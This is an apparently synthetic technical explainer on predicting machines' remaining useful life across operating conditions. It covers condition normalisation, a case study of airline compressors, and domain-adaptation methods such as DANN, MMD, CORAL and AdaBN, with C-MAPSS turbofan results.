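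Machines wear at different rates even when they do the same work. According to *Robust Condition-Based Operations & Maintenance* (2023), similar machines typically follow the same type of curve, such as an exponential rise, but with different parameters, because of small differences in manufacture and installation. Changing operating conditions add more variation. *Degradation-based residual life prediction under different environments* (2014) criticized most models for assuming a single population of components in one environment.

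Take-off, cruise and descent stress an aircraft engine differently, so the mix of flight phases affects both its sensor readings and how long it lasts. In *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction*, Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2023) treat engines on short, medium and long flights as separate domains, with five engines in each. Wang and colleagues add that a single engine operates at many altitudes and temperatures during its life, and give this as one reason why transferring models between engines is harder than between bearings or gears.

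The failure limit can also differ between operating conditions. *Remaining useful life estimation for deteriorating systems with time-varying operational conditions* (2016) gives each condition its own failure zone, so a level of wear that is tolerable in one can count as failure in another. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) points out that if a machine's wear depends on load but engineers measure its life in calendar time, they need to know its future load as well as its current state to determine its RUL. For example, a pump with 1,000 running hours left will last 50 days at 20 hours a day and 125 days at eight.

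### A sensor that reads 30 higher

Let $d$ be the fraction of its life that a machine has used, from 0 when new to 1 at failure. Suppose the machine wears in the same way at conditions A and B, but a sensor reads $100 + 5d$ at A and $130 + 5d$ at B.

A model trained only at condition A learns $d = (x - 100)/5$, which is exactly right at that condition. At condition B, the sensor reads 130 on a new machine, so the model infers $d = 6$. It reads 135 on a machine at the point of failure, which gives $d = 7$. The model therefore estimates that every machine at condition B has used at least six times its life. If a life is 200 flights, the predicted RUL of a new machine is −1,000 flights, or zero if the designers rule out negative values.

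An airline would soon notice that mistake, because the model identifies every healthy machine as worn out. The reverse case is worse. A model trained at condition B and run at condition A infers values of $d$ between −6 and −5, so it predicts at least 1,200 remaining flights right up to the moment of failure. With the usual cap, it predicts 125 remaining flights throughout.

A small sensor offset can cause prediction errors that checks for unusual readings would miss. Suppose the sensor reads $102 + 5d$ in the training condition and $100 + 5d$ on the machines in service. A machine in service that has used 60% of its life reads 103, which in the training data belongs to machines that have used 20%. The model therefore predicts 160 flights when 80 remain. The offset has produced a conditional shift even though the machine wears exactly as before.

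### What normalising by condition repairs

The usual remedy is to standardise each sensor separately within each operating condition:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the sensor's mean and standard deviation at condition $c$. If the records at both conditions cover whole lives evenly, the means in the example are 102.5 at A and 132.5 at B, and both standard deviations are 1.44. A machine that has used 60% of its life reads 103 at A and 133 at B, and both readings become $z = 0.35$. A model trained on $z$ at A then also predicts correctly at B.

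*Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) clusters the flights in the turbofan data into six groups by altitude, speed and throttle, then standardises each sensor channel within each group using data from the training engines only. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Functional Data Analysis* instead fits a regression from the operating settings to each sensor to estimate its value at any setting. This suits real flights better because their conditions do not fall into six distinct groups.

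The benefit of normalising by operating condition depends on whether the training data already cover the conditions. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, tested it on FD002 and FD004, where all six conditions occur in both training and test engines. Normalising lowered the RMSE of boosted decision trees from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles on FD002 and from 30.4 to 29.1 on FD004. The largest reduction, 2.3 cycles on FD004, was for a linear model, probably because the trees receive the altitude, speed and throttle settings and can learn a separate offset for each condition, which a linear model has less freedom to do.

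Part of the trees' gain from normalising arose because the unnormalised inputs included averages over the last ten flights, whatever their conditions. In the example above, with seven flights at condition A and three at B, the average is $109 + 5d$. One more flight at B raises it by 3, which is 60% of the change caused by a whole life of wear. When Adeel averaged only over earlier flights in the same condition and gave the trees the condition labels, the error on FD004 with unnormalised data was 28.1 cycles, one cycle lower than with normalised data, though the difference could be chance. On FD002 the same change reduced the error by only 0.4 cycles, and normalised data still gave better results.

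A lower RMSE did not always mean a better (lower) NASA score. On FD002, normalising raised the trees' score from 12,616 to 13,289, and the score rose for eight of ten random seeds. Nearly all the increase came from larger underestimates of remaining life, which waste useful life rather than make failures more likely. On FD004, the score fell from 7,462 to 6,538.

Normalising also has weaknesses, and the most awkward one arises when a fleet has not yet aged. If no source machine ran at condition B, engineers have to take the mean and standard deviation from the target machines. Suppose those are all in the first half of their lives, with readings from 130 to 132.5, a mean of 131.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72. A half-worn machine then gets $z = 1.73$, which at condition A belongs to a machine about to fail. The normalised readings cover the same range in both fleets, but the inferred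 $d$ is exactly twice the true one. Subtracting a baseline from early flights avoids this, because all the machines are nearly new then. In Adeel's test, using the mean and spread from the first 30 flights gave RMSEs of 28.0 and 29.1, about the same as using whole-life statistics.

The operating condition may also change the shape of the sensor's response to wear. *Domain weighted distribution adaptation network* (2025), a study of gearboxes, attributes differences in features to wear, operating conditions and a nonlinear coupling between them. If the reading at B in the example were $130 + 5d^2$, it would rise slowly at first and then faster. After normalising, a new machine would appear 18% used and a half-used one 42%. These estimates are still wrong, though far better than $d = 6$.

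Finally, normalising does not correct for differences in wear rate or failure limit. Two machines with $z = 0.35$ have both used 60% of their lives, but if one lasts 200 flights and the other 300, they have 80 and 120 flights left. If the sensor responds to physical wear instead of the fraction of life used, a change in the failure limit also makes the 60% estimate wrong.

### Compressors in airline service

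The data in the compressor study by Zhang and colleagues show all of these difficulties at once. The compressors supplied air for the cabin and for de-icing on passenger aircraft in service. Every sensor channel varies widely with route, altitude, payload and weather, and none shows a visible trend over a unit's life.

To choose a health indicator, Zhang and colleagues scored each channel on three properties, averaged over all the service records. Rank correlation with flight hours made up half the score. The other two properties, each worth a quarter, were the channel's share of the overall variation and how steadily it moved in one direction. Surge margin scored clearly highest, mostly because of its correlation with flight hours. Mass flow and inlet temperature scored well on variation, but their variation came from flight conditions.

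Surge margin is the distance between a compressor's operating point and the point at which the airflow through it becomes unstable. Blade erosion, fouling and wider gaps at the blade tips all bring that point closer, so there is a physical reason to choose surge margin. That reason is important because half of the score is based on correlation with flight hours, which could also be high for a sensor that merely drifts. The averages also seem to include the units later used for testing, which slightly breaches the separation between training and test machines.

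A compressor's surge margin is small in climb and cruise, when the compressor runs fast and close to its surge limit, and large in descent, when it runs slowly. This variation is about as large as the whole decline in the margin from wear over thousands of flight hours, so a single measurement is almost useless for judging wear unless the flight regime is known. Zhang and colleagues kept only the high-speed measurements, where the margin responds most to wear, and averaged them over a sliding window of flight hours.

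The installation position adds an offset of its own. Compressors in different positions start with different margins, so the same value can belong to a nearly new unit in one position and a nearly finished one in another. The remedy is the early baseline described above, applied to one unit at a time. From the first window's margin $SM_0$, the later margin $SM$ and the flight hours $t$, the study computes two features:

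$$f_A = \frac{SM}{t}, \qquad f_B = \frac{SM_0 - SM}{t}$$

The feature $f_B$ is the average loss of margin per hour. The paper describes both features as relative to the unit's own starting point, but the baseline cancels out of $f_B$ and not $f_A$. Even if the margin never changes, $f_A$ falls tenfold between hours 700 and 7,000, so it probably reflects running time to a large extent. The model also receives the running time encoded as sines and cosines, with a period that is either fixed for the fleet or set for each unit.

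### Lifetimes that a two-unit model cannot know

The two training compressors lasted 6,900 and 6,300 hours, and the three test compressors lasted 6,600, 9,665 and 11,300 hours. At 5,000 hours, the test compressor that lasted 6,600 hours had 24% of its life left, and the one that lasted 11,300 hours had 56%. Because the two training lifetimes were nearly equal, a model could not learn from them how to tell such units apart.

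A fixed period makes matters worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that late in a long life the sines and cosines take values that the training units never reached. If the period equals the mean training life, as in their later 18-unit test, the problem is simply that the pattern repeats. With a period of 6,600 hours, hour 8,000 has the same sine and cosine as hour 1,400. The 11,300-hour unit has 29% of its life left at hour 8,000, while the training units had about 79% left at hour 1,400.

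To fix this, the study estimates each unit's lifetime from its early record and uses that estimate as the period. It fits a straight line to the early surge margin and extends it down to a failure level. It sets that level from the training units' average final margin, expressed as a fraction of their starting margin. If the margin starts at 20%, the failure level is 12% and the line falls by 0.8 points per 1,000 hours, the estimated lifetime is 10,000 hours.

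The table gives mean errors in flight hours. The boosted trees and the Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, are the published models. The last column is calculated from the published lifetimes. It uses the running-time rule to estimate the share of life left as $1 - t/6{,}600$ (zero after 6,600 hours), then converts that share to hours as the study does.

| Test compressor | Lifetime | Trees, fixed period | Trees, estimated period | Gaussian process, estimated period | Clock only |
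|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 | about 1,530 |
| Different aircraft, matching position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 | about 0 |
| Different aircraft, different position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 | 2,350 |

The errors vary with the units' lifetimes. Zhang and colleagues rank the cases by how much the installation differs from that of the training units, but the error for the unit from the same aircraft as the training units was twelve times that for the unit from another aircraft. The only unit that matched the training units' position was also the only one that matched their lifetime, so we cannot tell from these three units how much position itself matters.

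For a unit that lasts longer than the two training units, the clock rule's mean error is half the difference in lifetimes. The fixed-period trees did no better than this on the 9,665-hour unit and only somewhat better on the 11,300-hour one. A physics-based model, which assumes a steady loss of margin with random fluctuations, was worse than the trees in every case, with errors of 1,477 to 2,690 hours. It takes its wear rate from the training units, and that rate was wrong for the others.

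Estimating the lifetime helped most where the early trend was stable. The Gaussian process cut the error by 61% for the 11,300-hour unit, but by less for the 9,665-hour unit, whose estimated lifetime was 21% too high. Simply dividing the running hours by that estimate would have given a mean error of about 840 hours on the same scoring, less than that of either published model. The sensors seem to have helped mainly by providing the early lifetime estimate, while the elaborate model seems to have added little or done some harm.

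### Eighteen compressors, each held out in turn

In the leave-one-out test of all 18 complete records, Zhang and colleagues set the fixed period to the mean life of the 17 training units, and the trees had a mean error of 1,276 hours. Training on 17 units instead of two did not solve the problem, because one period was still used for units with very different lives. With an estimated period, the mean error was 426 hours for the trees and 412 hours for the Gaussian process.

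The paper describes units 02, 09 and 11 as failures of the method, with Gaussian-process errors of 877, 1,129 and 1,283 hours. Estimating the period gave larger errors on units 02 and 09 than the fixed period did (734 and 716 hours), but it reduced the error on unit 11 from 2,141 hours. The results table shows a fourth unit with a large error, 07, where estimating the period reduced the error from 2,955 to 962 hours. The method therefore beat the fixed period on 16 of 18 units, one more than the paper's text reports.

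The three singled-out units shared a warning sign early in life, when their surge margin showed hardly any consistent direction. The study measures this as the difference between the number of upward and downward steps, divided by the total number of steps. The three units averaged 0.013 and the other fifteen 0.081. Over a thousand steps, that means about 507 in one direction and 493 in the other, compared with 540 and 460. With so weak a trend, a straight line fitted to the early record mostly reflects noise, as does the lifetime estimated from it.

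Zhang and colleagues propose using the measure to flag units with low scores, which would get wider uncertainty intervals and longer observation before anyone acts on their predictions. The idea is sensible, but the only evidence for it is the three failures that suggested it. Unit 07 is among the fifteen others, so the flag might well miss it. They also compute the score from the first 20% of a unit's observations, but an operator cannot know when 20% of an unfinished life has passed. Using a fixed number of flight hours would avoid that problem.

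All 18 records come from one health-monitoring platform, run by Collins Aerospace, whose parent group funded the study and employs one of its three authors. The aircraft type and fleet size are confidential, and other researchers need the owner's approval to use the data. Converting predictions to hours with each unit's true lifetime also makes the errors look smaller. The method bases its failure level on the surge margin when mechanics removed each compressor, so because of planned removals, the level partly reflects the airlines' removal policies. An airline that removes compressors later would need a different level, and its lifetime estimates would be too short until it had removed some of its own.

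## Unsupervised domain adaptation by matching features

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network learns a correction during training, whereas engineers design corrections such as condition normalisation and early-life baselines by hand. The network receives sensor data from the target machines without failure times, and training adjusts its internal features until their distribution is about the same for source and target machines.

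### The task and its assumption

The training data are source windows $x_i$ with their RUL values $y_i$, and target windows $x_j$ without them. The aim is to train one predictor with a small error on the target. Wang and colleagues credit de Oliveira da Costa and colleagues with the first such method for turbofans, in 2019.

The network has two parts. A feature extractor turns a window $x$ into a list of numbers $f$, and a regressor turns $f$ into a predicted RUL. Most methods train both parts on a sum of two terms:

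$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RUL}} + \alpha\, D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RUL}}$ is the average prediction error on the source windows, $D$ measures the difference between the source and target feature distributions, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the source-only model.

All of these methods assume that the relation between features and RUL is the same in the source and target domains, so that $p_S(y \mid f) = p_T(y \mid f)$. De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues state this more loosely, saying that the mapping must be "somewhat similar across domains". The assumption cannot be checked during training because that would require target RUL values.

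The assumption is reasonable for the sensor that reads 30 higher at condition B, because an extractor can learn to subtract the offset. It fails if the target machines wear at a different rate, and changing the features cannot correct this unless the rate of wear is also visible in the window, for example as a slope over its 30 flights.

The assumption also limits how closely the features should be matched. If the relation between features and RUL is the same in both domains and the feature distributions match exactly, the RUL distributions must match too. They do not match when the target fleet has no worn machines, so methods for fleets that have not yet failed have to handle this difference separately.

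### Training against a domain classifier

De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues measure the difference between source and target with a third network, the domain classifier. It takes the features of a window and outputs $\hat d$, the estimated probability that the window came from the target. The classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln(1-\hat d)$ for a source window and $-\ln \hat d$ for a target window. A target window adds 0.11 to the loss if $\hat d = 0.9$ and 2.30 if $\hat d = 0.1$.

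If the classifier separates the two groups easily, the features still differ. The combined loss therefore subtracts the classifier's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_d$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the RUL error on source windows. Training adjusts the extractor and the regressor to make $\mathcal{L}$ small, and the classifier to make it large. The classifier therefore gets better at separating the groups while the extractor changes the features to make them harder to separate. This opposition gives adversarial training its name.

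One training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of source windows and a random batch of target windows, repeating windows from the smaller data set so that both supply equally many batches.
2. The extractor computes features for both batches. The regressor predicts RUL for the source windows only, and the classifier estimates the origin of every window.
3. The program computes both losses and the gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would raise or lower them.
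4. It updates each part of the network, with learning rate $\lambda$:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \lambda\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \quad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \quad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \lambda \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

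The subscripts $f$, $y$ and $d$ stand for the extractor, the regressor and the classifier. Only the minus sign inside the first bracket is unusual. Ordinary software for training networks does not apply it, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the classifier. This layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed the method further, and its title gave the method its usual name, DANN.

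The value of $\alpha$ can determine whether a parameter of the extractor increases or decreases. Suppose that for one parameter the gradient of the RUL loss is 0.3 and the gradient of the domain loss is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bracket is $0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and the parameter decreases, as it would under the RUL loss alone. With $\alpha = 1$, the bracket is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the parameter increases, which raises the RUL error on the source.

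Nejjar and colleagues raise the reversal factor gradually, following the original DANN schedule. If $l$ is the share of training completed, the factor is $2/(1+e^{-10l}) - 1$, which is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. The extractor thus begins to learn features that predict RUL before the classifier has much influence on them.

When the classifier does no better than chance, its average loss on each batch is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Matched features can produce this loss, but so can constant features or a classifier that is too small or badly trained. The RUL loss prevents constant features on the source, because they would give the same prediction for every input, but it does not stop the extractor from discarding information that matters only on the target.

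*LAMA-Net* (Joseph and Lalwani, 2022) guards against this loss of information with an extra network that reconstructs the original sensor window from the compressed features, for both source and target data. Wang and colleagues caution that reconstruction can also preserve noise.

Wang and colleagues say DANN's main limitation is the need to balance its two losses. A related method, adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), avoids this by training in two stages. Engineers first train an extractor and regressor on source data. They then freeze the regressor and adjust the extractor on target windows until a domain classifier can no longer tell target features from source features. But no RUL loss constrains the extractor in the second stage. Wang and colleagues also report that adversarial training is slow, can fail to converge, and sometimes aligns some of the features while losing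 signs of wear.

Both methods match only $p(f)$, the overall distribution of features. They can undo even complicated changes in how a sensor responds, but they cannot directly correct a change in how long a machine lasts at a given level of wear.

### Measuring the gap without a classifier

Discrepancy methods replace the classifier with a formula for the distance between two sets of features. The most common is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues published in 2012 as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It needs a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that measures how similar two feature values are. *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) gives the squared distance as

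$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(f_S, f_S')] + \mathbb{E}[k(f_T, f_T')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(f_S, f_T)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity between two windows from the same group, and the last is the average similarity between a source window and a target window. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the extractor outputs a single number. One source window has the feature 0 and an RUL of 100 flights, and another has the feature 1 and an RUL of 20. Two target machines also have 100 and 20 flights left, but a sensor offset gives them the features 2 and 3. With the kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the averages over all pairs, counting each window's similarity to itself, are:

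| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target features | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Similarity within the source | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Similarity within the target | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Similarity between source and target | 0.222 | 0.803 |
| MMD² | 1.162 | 0 |
| Predicted RUL on the target | −60 and −140 | 100 and 20 |

The predictions come from the straight line $100 - 80f$, which fits the source exactly. Once the extractor has learned to remove the offset of 2, the same line also fits the target.

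A different extractor could also bring the MMD to zero by turning the target's 2 into 1 and its 3 into 0. The two sets of features would again be identical, but the worn machine with 20 flights left would get a prediction of 100. The MMD is the same in both cases because it compares the groups as wholes and doesn't use the labels. A complete reversal is unlikely when the offset is small, because one extractor processes both groups and has to put the source windows in the right order. Smaller mismatches of the same kind are harder to rule out.

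The kernel's width matters a great deal. With a width of 0.1 instead of 1, the MMD² in the example is 1.000 at offsets of both 2 and 1.5, so training gets no signal that the offset is shrinking. Nejjar and colleagues sum five Gaussian kernels with bandwidth parameters from 0.01 to 100, so that at least one is likely to suit the data.

Small batches also make the estimate noisy. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased version, which leaves out each window's similarity to itself. In the example, this version gives 0.77 before alignment and −0.39 afterwards, although a squared distance cannot be negative. Real batches are larger. Nejjar and colleagues use 256 windows from each group at a time. Joseph and Lalwani apply the MMD at two points in their network, the compressed features and the layer just before the final prediction.

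*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) is simpler still. *Deep CORAL* (2016) builds it into the training of a network by penalising the difference between the two covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

$$D_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

The number of features is $d$, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The method needs no kernel. But it would not help in the example above, because the features 0 and 1 have the same variance as 2 and 3. The loss is zero before any alignment, while the predictions are still −60 and −140. Engineers must remove differences in the mean some other way, for instance by scaling each data set separately. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) states that the method covers only second-order statistics.

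Both distances, like the domain classifier, address a change in $p(f)$. Wang and colleagues find them quicker and more stable to train than adversarial methods, and better suited to moderate shifts than to large, strongly nonlinear ones. Some recent networks use the MMD and a domain classifier together, which takes more computation.

### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned slope $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. In service, such a layer normally uses the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, replace them with those of the target:

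$$f' = \gamma\,\frac{f - \mu_T}{\sigma_T} + \beta$$

Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) changes only a network's normalisation statistics. It is based on the hypothesis that the weights hold information about the labels, while the statistics hold information specific to a data set. The evidence offered is that a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from these statistics alone which of two image collections a batch came from. This supports the claim about the statistics much more than the claim about the weights.

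In the example, the source features have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target features have a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. After normalisation, both pairs become −1 and 1, so the offset disappears without further training. AdaBN has no trade-off weight, and adaptation needs the trained network and target windows but no source data. Nejjar and colleagues had to add a normalisation layer after each of their three convolutional layers to use it for RUL.

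AdaBN corrects shifts in the average and spread of individual features. It is the same operation as normalising by operating condition, applied inside the network, and it has the same weakness when the target machines are all young.

### Separate alignment for each flight phase

A single domain classifier can match the wrong windows when the source and target spend different shares of time in each flight phase. Suppose steady flight makes up 30% of the windows from short flights and 70% of those from long flights. To make the overall distributions equal, training has to give 40 of every 100 long-flight windows the features of climb or descent on short flights, even though those 40 come from steady flight. The regressor then processes them as if they came from climb or descent.

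Nejjar and colleagues therefore use one domain classifier per phase of operation. They label each window as ascending, steady or descending by its rate of altitude change, with a threshold of half a foot per second. This is finer than the usual division into take-off, cruise and landing, since an aircraft that changes altitude in mid-cruise counts as climbing or descending. In the "hard" version, each window goes only to its own phase's classifier, so climbing windows from one domain are aligned with climbing windows from the other.

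Some windows fall between phases. The "soft" version adds a network that estimates the probability of each phase from the features. A window with probabilities of 0.6 for steady flight and 0.4 for descent counts towards those two classifiers with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues describe a similar change to the MMD, in which a separate distance is computed for each working condition.

This approach addresses differences in the mix of phases, a form of covariate shift, and differences in the readings within each phase. It depends on both fleets going through the same phases. It still ignores wear within a phase, so the classifier for climb may match a new engine with a worn one.

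### Weighting the source windows

When only the mix of readings differs, engineers can leave the features alone and change how much each source window counts. The classic weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

If hot-weather flights make up 10% of the source windows and 50% of the target windows, each hot-weather source window gets a weight of 5 and each remaining source window gets about 0.56. The weighted source data then has the same share of hot-weather windows as the target data.

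Weighting directly addresses covariate shift in the strict sense, but it does not correct conditional shift or help with readings that never occur in the source. It can also greatly reduce the effective size of the training set. If the hot-weather windows all come from three engines, half of the weighted error now depends on those three.

Source and target densities are difficult to estimate for windows of hundreds of numbers, so methods for deep networks use substitutes for these estimates. Nejjar and colleagues describe a method that combines a domain classifier with weights based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Source windows that resemble the target get larger weights.

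### Matching windows with the same remaining life

The reversed extractor in the MMD example shows why researchers turned to *conditional alignment*, which matches $p(f \mid y)$, the distribution of features among windows with the same RUL. Conditional alignment would pair the worn target machine with the worn source machine. It also does not require the two fleets to have the same mix of ages, so in principle it can handle label shift. But the target's RUL values are unknown, so the method has to use the network's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, instead.

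Classification methods align one class at a time, but RUL is continuous and has no classes. Wang and colleagues describe methods that divide life into stages and compute an MMD for each stage, though it remains unclear how many stages to use and where to put the boundaries. Another method avoids stages by giving less weight in the adversarial loss to pairs of windows with very different RUL values, using predicted values for the target windows.

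Yang, Ren and Luo (2024), in *COD*, compare the whole relation at once. Their distance, the conditional operator discrepancy, has two parts:

$$d^2 = \lVert U_S - U_T \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(C_S + C_T - 2C_{ST}\right)$$

The operator $U$ describes how the average features change with the label, and $C$ describes how widely the features spread around that average. For a single feature with standard deviations $s$ and $t$ around the average, the second part is $(s-t)^2$. A kernel on the labels treats windows with similar RUL values as near neighbours, so the method needs no stages. Yang and colleagues developed and tested it on images.

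Their training also includes a term that matches the overall distributions, because early pseudo-labels are poor and could send training in the wrong direction. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review, similarly criticizes joint adaptation networks, an older approach, because they depend on accurate pseudo-labels and can perform worse when the shift is severe.

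Wrong pseudo-labels are a particular problem when source and target machines wear at different rates. Suppose a target machine with 200 flights left has exactly the same features as a source machine with 100 left. The network predicts 100 and uses that as the pseudo-label. Because the features match those of source machines with 100 flights left, the measured conditional discrepancy is zero and the error remains. These methods are meant to correct conditional shift, but they can correct only the part that is measurable with the pseudo-labels.

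Choo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder*, found a related fault in batch sampling. Random batches mix different stages of wear, so the MMD can indicate a gap between machines that are already aligned. In the numerical example after alignment, the MMD² would be 0.79 if a source batch happened to contain only the feature 0 and a target batch only 1.

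Choo and colleagues divide each machine's vibration record into stages at the points where they detect a change in its behaviour. They set the number of stages from the target's data and use the same number for the source. Every batch then draws source and target windows from the same stage. The method learns a health indicator from run-to-failure records of both source and target machines. This is a serious restriction, because anyone who has a target machine's complete record also knows when it failed, and can therefore work out its RUL values.

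### Keeping the regressor's scale

Matching feature distributions can change their scale as a side effect, and regression is more sensitive to scale than classification is. If all the features double, a classifier often gives the same answer because the window stays on the same side of the boundary, but a linear regressor without an offset doubles its prediction, for example from 50 flights to 100.

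Nejjar, Wang and Fink (2023), in *DARE-GRAM*, start from the formula for the best linear regressor. If the rows of $Z$ are the features of the windows and $Y$ holds the labels, the least-squares weights are

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

The Gram matrix $Z^\top Z$ measures the size of the features and how they vary together. Its inverse can differ greatly between source and target even when the features themselves are close. For example, two uncorrelated features might have sums of squares of 100 and 0.10 on the source, and 100 and 0.05 on the target. The second diagonal entry of the Gram matrix differs by only 0.05, but the corresponding entry of the inverse is 10 on the source and 20 on the target. With the same $Z^\top Y$, the second feature's weight would double.

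DARE-GRAM therefore aligns the inverses instead of the features. It keeps only as many of the strongest directions as it needs to account for a set share of the total, and discards weak ones like the second feature here. One loss term reduces the angle between the columns of the source and target inverses, and another reduces the difference between the sizes of the strongest directions. The method was not designed specifically for machinery.

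Matching the inverse Gram matrices of source and target features addresses a shift in the features' scale and correlation, which can make a regressor that suits the source fit the target poorly. However, the least-squares formula for the best weights also contains the target's labels, which are unknown. If target machines with the same features last twice as long, their inverse Gram matrix is the same as the source's, but the best weights are twice as large.

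### Conditions that change during a machine's life

Most of these methods treat the target as a group of machines under one set of conditions. A gearbox whose load changes every week produces a mixture, and run-to-failure tests usually hold the load constant. *Domain weighted distribution adaptation network* uses constant-condition failures to predict RUL under changing conditions. It proceeds in three steps:

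- It trains an RUL model on the constant-condition records, to learn which features follow wear.
- It finds a weight for each constant condition, using windows that the target machine recorded while still healthy.
- It adjusts the feature distributions by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another at the least total cost, to deal with the interaction between load and wear.

Fitting the weights on healthy windows is sensible because those windows differ mostly because of load, not wear. But they contain little information about how load affects a worn gearbox, so the third step has to account for most of that effect. It addresses the change in readings as conditions alternate, including the part that depends on wear.

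Wang and colleagues describe an LSTM whose memory has several sub-cells that update in different ways. One domain classifier aligns the sub-cells and another aligns the features as a whole, so that both short-term and long-term patterns match across domains.

Zhang and colleagues object that methods for handling changing operating conditions assume the sensors contain a coherent wear signal, which is not true of the raw records of their airline compressors. They also point out that units of the same design can differ three- or fourfold in service life, and argue that aligning features alone cannot remove the error from a time scale learned on the source fleet.

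## Accuracy gains and losses in adaptation experiments

Adaptation experiments usually compare the adapted model with a source-only model and a target-only model on the same target machines. The target-only model trains on the target's failure times, which an operator would not have, so its error gives a rough idea of how low the adapted model's error could go. Either comparison can be misleading if researchers set up the reference model badly.

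### Twelve transfers between turbofan sets

De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues started this line of work in 2019, when they trained an LSTM against a domain classifier on all twelve source–target pairs of the C-MAPSS datasets. They ran each pair ten times. The table gives the mean RMSE, in cycles, on the target's test engines.

| Source | Target | Source-only | Adapted | Target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
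| FD001 | FD002 | 71.7 | 48.6 | 17.8 |
| FD001 | FD003 | 51.2 | 45.9 | 12.5 |
| FD001 | FD004 | 73.9 | 43.8 | 21.3 |
| FD002 | FD001 | 164.8 | 28.1 | 13.6 |
| FD002 | FD003 | 154.0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| FD002 | FD004 | 37.8 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| FD003 | FD001 | 49.9 | 31.7 | 13.6 |
| FD003 | FD002 | 70.3 | 44.6 | 17.8 |
| FD003 | FD004 | 69.3 | 47.9 | 21.3 |
| FD004 | FD001 | 188.0 | 31.5 | 13.6 |
| FD004 | FD002 | 20.9 | 24.9 | 17.8 |
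| FD004 | FD003 | 157.3 | 27.8 | 12.5 |

Adaptation lowered the error on eleven of the twelve pairs, and the average fell from 92.4 to 37.0 cycles. Models trained only on labeled target data averaged 16.3 cycles. Even the most impressive result, from FD004 to FD001, had more than twice the error of the model trained on target labels.

The exception is FD004 to FD002, where adaptation raised the error from 20.9 to 24.9, a case of negative transfer. Both sets cover the same six operating conditions, and FD002's only fault is one of the two in FD004, so the source-only model was already within about three cycles of the target-only one, which left little room for improvement. Alignment may have raised the error because FD004 contains engines with fan faults and FD002 does not, so making the two feature distributions equal pushes some compressor-fault windows towards fan-fault features. Some of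 the ten adapted runs beat the source-only model, but an operator without target failure times could not have told which ones.

### How scaling widened the gap

An RMSE of 188 cycles is strange because the training labels only ran from 0 to 125. If the predictions and true values both stayed in about that range, the error could not get near 188. The source-only network, whose output layer was unrestricted, must have predicted lives far above 125 cycles or far below zero. Clipping its predictions to the label range would have removed most of that error. A model that always predicted 0 or always predicted 125 would have an RMSE of about 72 if the true values were spread evenly over that range.

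The team's data preparation probably explains much of this. They scaled each of the four sets to between 0 and 1 using that set's own smallest and largest values. One of their stated reasons was to "induce a higher discrepancy between domains", since the sets were otherwise too similar for adaptation to make sense.

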